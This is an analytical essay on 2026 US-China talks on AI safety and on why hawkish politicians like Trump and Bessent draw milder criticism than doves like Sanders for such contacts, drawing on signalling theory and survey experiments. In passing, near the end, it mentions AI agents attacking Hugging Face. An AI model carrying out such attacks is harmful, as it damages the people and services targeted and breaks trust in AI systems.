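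When Bessent addressed the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, he had to defend the dialogue to an audience that favours engagement without saying anything hawks could use against him. He said that the two countries would swap best practices for testing advanced models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command". The aim was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said, before giving the warning about having no illusions, as The Straits Times reported. He also said that the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple" from China, meaning that it wanted to depend less on Chinese supplies without ending trade, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

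Elsewhere in the same speech, Bessent was much warmer, portraying the relationship between Trump and Xi as a genuine friendship, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same guests that China's "great rejuvenation" and making America great again could "complement each other". Bessent probably wasn't so naive as to believe that Xi's affection for Trump would hold Beijing to its word. Polite exaggeration is normal at a gala, and he also said in the speech that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

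On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The rules covered data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the summit that remote access had been "curtailed" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He said competition had nothing to do with the agreement on military decisions.

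The restrictions are strong evidence against a charge of appeasement, because Washington tightened the controls that Beijing wanted it to relax.

In December 2025, Trump announced that American companies could sell China the H200 under licence. This Nvidia chip is more powerful than any that Biden's government had allowed them to sell there. A hawk could point to this change instead, but Trump announced it five months before he and Xi agreed to discuss AI, so he can't have made it in exchange for talks on safety. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders because China was trying to build its own chips. Gewirtz had told ChinaTalk in May that Chinese regulators were forbidding such purchases for fear of giving Washington leverage. The governments' 2026 announcements show no sign of a trade of chips for safety, though none of this rules out a later one.

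Hawks seem to have given the exchange of testing practices less scrutiny than it deserves. Bucknall and colleagues had warned that joint work on evaluations could expose sensitive information. Sheehan acknowledges that such exchanges carry a risk, but he thinks the two sides can safely share fairly general information and that America would gain from it. He says Chinese laboratories test for extreme risks far less thoroughly than American ones, partly because they are busy complying with their government's other rules. Better tests in China might catch a dangerous model before criminals use it against American targets. That argument depends on Washington keeping the most revealing details to itself, and Bessent has not said which details he would withhold.

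Another objection comes from his own June speech, in which he told the Economic Club that "America will write the rules of the next economy" and that authoritarian systems would use standards for their own advantage. He had made much the same complaint about Sanders's panel in April. Sharing best practices differs from writing a joint standard, but the difference becomes small if companies in both countries adopt the practices. This objection is close to the R Street Institute's worry about leaving technical norms to the Treasury.

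### Critics who called the talks empty

The analysts who criticised the talks by name mostly said that these would achieve little, and did not claim that Beijing had fooled anyone. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wrote in War on the Rocks, a national security website, that the September summit "yielded little progress on AI". He expected the incident channel to be of little use because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating in a crisis. He thought binding rules were not possible because neither government wanted to slow down, and that China suspected American talk of safety was a way to lock it into second place. At best, he hoped each side would understand the other's position better.

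Bresnick's objection to the channel is good, and the unanswered crisis call during the spy balloon incident supports it. But Bessent said nothing to suggest that Washington would neglect its own defences because it expected a warning.

Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute called the summit "pageantry and procrastination" and thought it had little substance by design. His remark covers the whole visit, including trade and Taiwan, so it criticizes the AI dialogue only indirectly. Kennedy had complained before the summit about a "vacuum of leadership" on AI, and he added that having few guardrails probably suited both Trump and Xi "just fine". That charge of cynicism has more evidence behind it than a charge of naivety does, since Trump had called the danger a hoax while his Treasury secretary was negotiating a way to report it.

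In Shenzhen, Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. His position is at least consistent with a dialogue that exchanges information but sets no binding limits, so critics who wanted such limits had reason to be disappointed. Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded that month to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer on losing control of AI. She called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

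Some Senate Democrats were also wary of Trump's dealings with China. Richard Blumenthal had warned in May about intellectual property theft. On 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about the meeting. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi. Schumer wanted tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China could buy, but he was not demanding that Trump stop discussing AI safety.

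It is unclear how many Republicans opposed the talks. Senator James Lankford supported the administration's approach in May, but other Republicans in Congress may not have shared his view. Cooper works for a conservative institution but does not speak for the party, and the doubters inside the administration stayed anonymous. Republicans who disliked the talks may have preferred to complain privately to a president of their own party, so the absence of a prominent Republican attack would be weak evidence of approval.

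### The senators who asked for more

On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump to support the talks and urge him to go further. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, signed the letter and published extracts in the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

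The senators wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. They asked the two presidents to discuss oversight, human control over autonomous systems and technical ways to check that each side kept its promises. They also asked Trump to consider a pause in development by both countries, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*. Bessent had dismissed a different kind of pause earlier that month, in which America would stop while China carried on.

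In their letter, the senators anticipated the charge of naivety. They called existing safeguards in both countries insufficient and said they were unsure how consistently China applied its own testing rules. They also said Congress should strengthen American safeguards without waiting for a deal with Beijing. As a precedent, they cited the verified nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is weaker than they suggested, because AI training is much harder to check than missile silos. They acknowledged the difficulty by asking for detailed technical work on verification, but that work would have to be finished before a pause could start.

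Warren signed this letter the same day she appeared beside Schumer. Wanting limits on chip sales is compatible with wanting a safety agreement, as most outside experts who support talks also argue. Her position is in practice fairly close to Bessent's, apart from the pause and the formal agreement.

Five days earlier, 29 House Democrats had written to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for "sustained and substantive" dialogue. Bessent could have endorsed most of what they wanted. They asked for "focused and practical" talks that would lower the risk of miscalculation and deal with dangers that neither country could manage alone, according to News' *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China* (2026).

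No Republican signed the senators' letter, but that isn't evidence that they all opposed the talks. A Republican who supported the talks might still have rejected a pause or not wanted to sign a Democratic letter six weeks before the midterm elections. Well under half of the Senate's Democrats signed it, so it does not show that the whole party wanted a deal either.

By late November Bessent could point to progress on two of the senators' requests: the planned exchange on testing and the spoken understanding on human control. The governments had not announced a verification method or a pause. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view", and AsiaOne listed tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce as its unfinished business.

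## Why the same contact costs some people more than others

Critics called Senator Bernie Sanders a dupe for discussing AI with two Chinese scholars in April 2026. Donald Trump and Scott Bessent then negotiated with the Chinese government itself and drew milder criticism. A common explanation is that hawks can make peace with less political damage than doves. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who had built his career on anti-communism and won wide approval at home for visiting Beijing in 1972.

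| Who engaged | Reputation on the rival | How public | Main charge | Documented penalty | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American scientists at Pugwash, from 1957 | Mostly doves on Moscow | Closed meetings, public statements | Useful idiots | No White House greeting in 1964, less influence | Kept meeting, chose delegates with critics in mind |
| Biden officials in Geneva, 2024 | Fairly hawkish, kept chip controls | Announced in advance, closed | Hardly any by name | None known | More guarded, still open to narrow cooperation |
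| Experts in unofficial dialogues | Mixed, many from defence | Closed, some published texts | Naivety, secrecy | None known | Those who spoke publicly kept attending |
| Sanders, April 2026 | Dove | Livestreamed | Naivety, useful idiot, appeasement, instrument of Beijing | None known | Kept calling for a treaty |
| Trump and Bessent, 2026 | Hawkish, though Trump eased some chip sales | Public summits, closed talks | Empty talks | None known | Kept talking, tightened chip controls |

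No one in the four AI cases appears to have lost office, funding or a security clearance because of the contact. The cases differ in how harshly critics spoke, which matters much less. The theory about hawks and doves mainly concerns voters' approval, and no poll seems to have measured how any of these contacts affected it. Sanders may have lost no support in Vermont, where voters have known his views for decades.

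### Why a hawk's proposal is more convincing

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, assume that a government knows more than voters about whether a policy will work. Voters can't just take its word, because they are also unsure what the politicians in charge want. But when a party proposes a policy it normally dislikes, voters may infer that strong evidence changed its mind. The paper identifies conditions under which a governing party's electoral prospects improve as its proposal becomes less typical of it. In 2005, Kenneth Schultz applied similar reasoning to peace overtures between rival states.

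An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose voters think talks with China on AI would be worthwhile in 30 out of 100 situations and a waste of time in the other 70, and that the president knows which situation he or she is in. Voters expect a dove to propose talks in all of the worthwhile situations and 80 per cent of the others. They expect a hawk to propose talks in 80 per cent of the worthwhile situations and only 10 per cent of the others.

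| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals when talks are worthwhile | 100% of 30 = 30 | 80% of 30 = 24 |
| Proposals when they are not | 80% of 70 = 56 | 10% of 70 = 7 |
| All proposals | 86 | 31 |
| Share of proposals that are worthwhile | 30 ÷ 86 = 35% | 24 ÷ 31 = 77% |

Voters would be right to give the hawk's proposal for talks more credit than the dove's, even if the two presidents used exactly the same words. A dove is only 1.25 times as likely to propose talks when they are worthwhile as when they are not (100 ÷ 80), while a hawk is eight times as likely (80 ÷ 10). However, the hawk's caution makes him miss 6 of the 30 worthwhile opportunities, all of which the dove takes.

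The dove's proposal still raises voters' confidence slightly, from 30 to 35 per cent. So the example explains why a dove fails to persuade people, but not why they become angry with him. They would become angry only if they also learned something bad about him, perhaps that he is softer than they had thought.

The hawk's advantage also disappears if voters suspect him of another motive. Suppose they think he wants a successful summit or a trade deal and would propose worthless talks 60 per cent of the time. He would then make 24 good proposals and 42 bad ones, and voters' confidence would rise only to 36 per cent, about the same as for the dove. This could apply to Trump, who had already eased some chip sales to China. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, writes that many China hawks joined Trump's second administration hoping to put the Pacific first. He says the fear that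 one of them, Elbridge Colby, had too much control over foreign policy proved "spectacularly wrong".

The argument also holds only if the person proposing talks knows more than the audience. A single senator probably knows little more than an attentive voter about what Beijing would accept, so even a very hawkish senator in Sanders's place would have given voters little new evidence about Beijing.

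Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish disputes about information, on which everyone could potentially agree, from disputes about values, on which they can't. Whether Beijing would report an AI accident is a question of information, and a hawk's support for talks might change some minds about it. But some critics objected to any partnership with the Chinese Communist Party, and a hawk's endorsement probably won't satisfy them because they would object even if the talks succeeded.

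### Testing the idea on American voters

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used survey experiments to test whether voters react this way. They ran one of these experiments in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans (Mattes and Weeks 2018). Respondents read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the two countries were at odds in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Democrat or a Republican. Half then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and the other half that he had changed nothing.

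Making the gesture raised disapproval of the dovish president by 35 percentage points and of the hawkish president by 12. The researchers then told respondents how China had reacted. When China took advantage of the gesture, the dove again lost more support. When China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval but the dove was still penalized.

Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the gap. Respondents were more confident that a gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it, as the signalling argument predicts. They were also more likely to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate. The second reason helps explain why a dove can lose approval even when his policy works, because success doesn't make him look less dovish.

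The experiment is good evidence on presidents who make military concessions, but it applies less well to the AI talks. President Richards pulled back troops before China had done anything in return. Sanders and the Americans in Geneva gave up nothing, so voters may punish such contacts much less. Respondents also judged the president directly, whereas real voters usually hear about a meeting from politicians and journalists who praise or attack it.

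Public opinion has also changed since 2017. By 2025, 53 per cent of Americans wanted friendly cooperation with China, up from 40 per cent a year earlier, according to The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (2026). A dove might now lose less public support for a gesture towards Beijing, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

A newer experiment suggests that the word "dove" is unpopular. YouGov's *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026) asked 1,107 Americans in March about the use of military force, with and without the labels "hawk" and "dove". With the labels, 38 per cent called themselves doves, 8 points fewer than the share who said, without the labels, that the country should rarely use force. The word "hawk" raised agreement from 14 to 20 per cent. The results suggest that a critic can do some damage to a participant just by calling him a dove,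 though the differences are modest, the poll's margin of error was 3.9 points, and the questions were about war, not AI.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, tested messages about an AI arms race with China. Most barely changed people's preferences, although one produced a 27 per cent drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. The researchers varied the message but not the person delivering it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether Americans react differently when a hawk, rather than a dove, proposes AI talks with Beijing.

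### The price of a dove's treaty

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that a dove who wants an agreement can still get one. They used a mathematical model and historical cases to study arms control treaties, which need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

In the model, the president knows whether the adversary will comply with an arms treaty, but the senator with the deciding vote doesn't. A hawkish president would sign only if the adversary were going to comply. A very dovish president wants to cut weapons anyway, so he might sign even if he expected the adversary to cheat. The senator therefore can't infer from his signature that the treaty is safe.

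A colleague who specialises in defence can reassure the senator. These specialists tend to be hawkish, so the president has to offer them something for their support, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Their endorsement is informative even when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because a specialist would demand more for backing an unsafe treaty. The researchers write that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could have gone to China too, "but his ticket would have been more expensive".

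Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of nuclear treaties. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush got theirs through the Senate easily. Jimmy Carter nearly won support for his by promising more defence spending, but then a series of crises made the Soviet Union look too dangerous. Barack Obama won approval for his, by 71 votes to 26, after agreeing to modernise the nuclear arsenal. The treaties and the times differed in many other ways, and four cases can't show how much the president's reputation mattered. The researchers also list 15 major arms control treaties since 1945. The Senate approved all nine that Republican presidents had signed and four of the six that Democrats had signed, but the difference is not statistically significant.

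No AI agreement with China has gone to the Senate, so the theory applies only loosely. Biden was planning technology restrictions at the time of the Geneva talks, and Trump tightened chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit. These restrictions may have been a way to make talking to Beijing politically acceptable, but if so, Trump, the supposed hawk, had to do this too. Both administrations had other reasons for their restrictions, and neither has described them as a concession made for the talks.

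### Party, publicity and timing

Party loyalty could explain the different reactions without any signalling. Sanders votes with the Democrats and Trump leads the Republicans, and the members of Congress known to have attacked the panel itself were all Republicans. Opinion on China has also become more partisan. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, asked Americans to rate their feelings towards China and found a 16-point gap between the parties, the widest in half a century, according to The Star.

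Before Trump's May summit in Beijing, American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a poll that seems to show the effect of party loyalty. It classed 39 per cent of Americans as China hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. Even among these hawks, 55 per cent wanted Trump to seek a deal for closer economic cooperation, while 24 per cent wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies. They may have trusted Trump because he was their president or because they thought him tough, or they may have wanted cheaper goods. Asking the same question about a Democratic president would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

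Republicans have little general advantage with voters on China. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, found that voters trusted them over Democrats to manage relations with the country by only 4 points. Party loyalty also does not easily explain why Republicans hardly attacked the Democratic administration over the Geneva talks in 2024, an election year, though few of them may have noticed the meeting.

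Mattes and Weeks can separate party from reputation because they assigned the two at random. In real politics, party and reputation usually go together. Kreps and colleagues warn that hawkishness and partisan bias "may be indistinguishable" in a senator's behaviour. A senator who opposes a deal because he distrusts the adversary votes the same way as one who wants to deny the president a victory.

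**Publicity.** The panel was also much easier to attack than a closed meeting, because critics had names, video and a transcript. This probably explains much of why Sanders drew more criticism than the unofficial experts, whom most Americans have never heard of. It can't be the whole explanation, since Trump's summits received far more attention than the panel. Privacy doesn't always protect participants either, as the AI companies found after their meetings in Geneva.

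The AI incidents of 2026 changed how officials saw the risk, so the case for talks was stronger late in the year than in 2024. But timing can't explain much of the contrast between Sanders and Trump in the spring. Sanders's panel and Trump's Beijing summit were about two weeks apart, and Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Washington by then. Timing may help explain the later support for Trump's talks, which came after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

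The public seems to have changed its mind less than officials did. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that most voters would accept stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. The company had found a similar majority in March 2025, before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, though that poll asked about American companies becoming less competitive globally. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that Americans also care strongly about keeping their country's edge over China. People can hold both views, so hawks and doves can each cite a poll that supports their position.

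Comparing Sanders with Trump in the spring keeps the date roughly constant, but the two men differed in party, reputation, office and the kind of event they held. Some of Sanders's critics were also really attacking his bill to stop data centres. Comparing Geneva with Trump's talks is more useful for judging party loyalty. Both were closed talks between governments that kept or tightened their export controls, and the main complaint about both was that little would come of them. This suggests official status and a hard line on chips protected Americans in both parties, though the talks took place two years apart.

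Following one person over time keeps reputation and party fixed, but other things change. Sanders's private September briefing had no Chinese guests and followed a summer of AI incidents, so any difference in how critics treated it could have several causes. Bessent's duties and the evidence of danger both changed between his attack on the panel and his own talks.

No Republican known as a China hawk has livestreamed a discussion with the same two scholars. That would be the most informative case, because critics' reactions would show how much a tough reputation protects someone outside the executive branch. Researchers could get part of the answer sooner by repeating the President Richards experiment with AI talks, randomly varying the politician's party, reputation and office, whether the meeting was public, and whether a serious AI accident had just happened.

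### Experts who answer to no voters

Most researchers who join a dialogue never run for office, so a fall in public approval does them little direct harm. Their careers depend on employers, funders, colleagues and, if they hope to enter government, the next administration. These groups may also react differently to hawks and doves.

The best evidence comes from Cerny and Truex's *Under Pressure* (2024), a draft study of Americans who work on foreign policy. In 2023 they emailed a survey to 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and other organisations, and 495 completed it. They also interviewed 55 people, most of whom knew East Asia well. Interviewees who favoured engagement with China mostly avoided calling themselves doves and preferred words such as "pragmatic" or "balanced". One said that people in Washington consider doves naive.

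About 22 per cent of the respondents said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of the 75 who described the pressure, 60 said it was to be more hawkish. About 34 per cent of the quarter of respondents with the least confrontational views reported social pressure, compared with 16 per cent of the quarter with the most confrontational views. Women, Asian respondents and Black respondents also reported it more often, so the risk of taking part in a dialogue may depend partly on who the participant is.

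The researchers also asked a random half of the respondents to give their names, to see whether people sounded tougher when someone could identify them. Giving names made little difference overall, but among people who had reported pressure, those who gave their names were more hawkish on several questions, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. This finding is tentative because the researchers had not planned to test that group, which had only 108 people.

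The researchers had expected junior staff to be the most affected, but the experiment didn't show this. Senior people who gave their names rated China about five points lower on a 100-point scale than senior people who stayed anonymous. But in the interviews, younger people seemed to feel the pressure more, especially if they wanted a government job. People who had no plans to serve in government again generally spoke more freely. That fits the unofficial AI dialogues, where retired officials such as Jack Shanahan defend their participation under their own names.

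Most of the pressure Cerny and Truex describe did not involve a penalty. Direct censorship was unusual, though one interviewee said a boss had blocked an article for criticising current China policy too strongly. A survey respondent said superiors had pushed for language that made China sound more threatening. A few people left the field in response, but more often people kept their recommendations and presented them in the language of threat. Michael Cerny told The Wire China that this makes people appear more confrontational than they are.

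Only 6.3 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more eager to answer. Only 56 respondents were Republicans or leaned Republican. The questions weren't about AI, and the fieldwork ended before Trump made talks with Beijing his own policy, which may have made such contacts safer. Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute disputes the idea of groupthink altogether. He told The Wire China that people in Washington share a concern about China but still argue vigorously about what to do, for example over TikTok and American investment in Chinese companies.

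The signalling argument applies slightly differently to experts, because they are more like the defence specialist in Kreps and colleagues' model than the president. A senator who knows little about AI could reasonably take a retired general's support for talks more seriously than a scholar's if the scholar has always favoured engagement. The general's reputation makes his advice more persuasive but, as Shanahan found, it doesn't protect him from criticism.

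Experts also miss out on the approval that a hawkish President Richards gained in the experiment because respondents learned that his gesture had worked. An expert whose private conversation helps prevent an accident may be unable to tell anyone, while critics can attack him as soon as the meeting becomes public.
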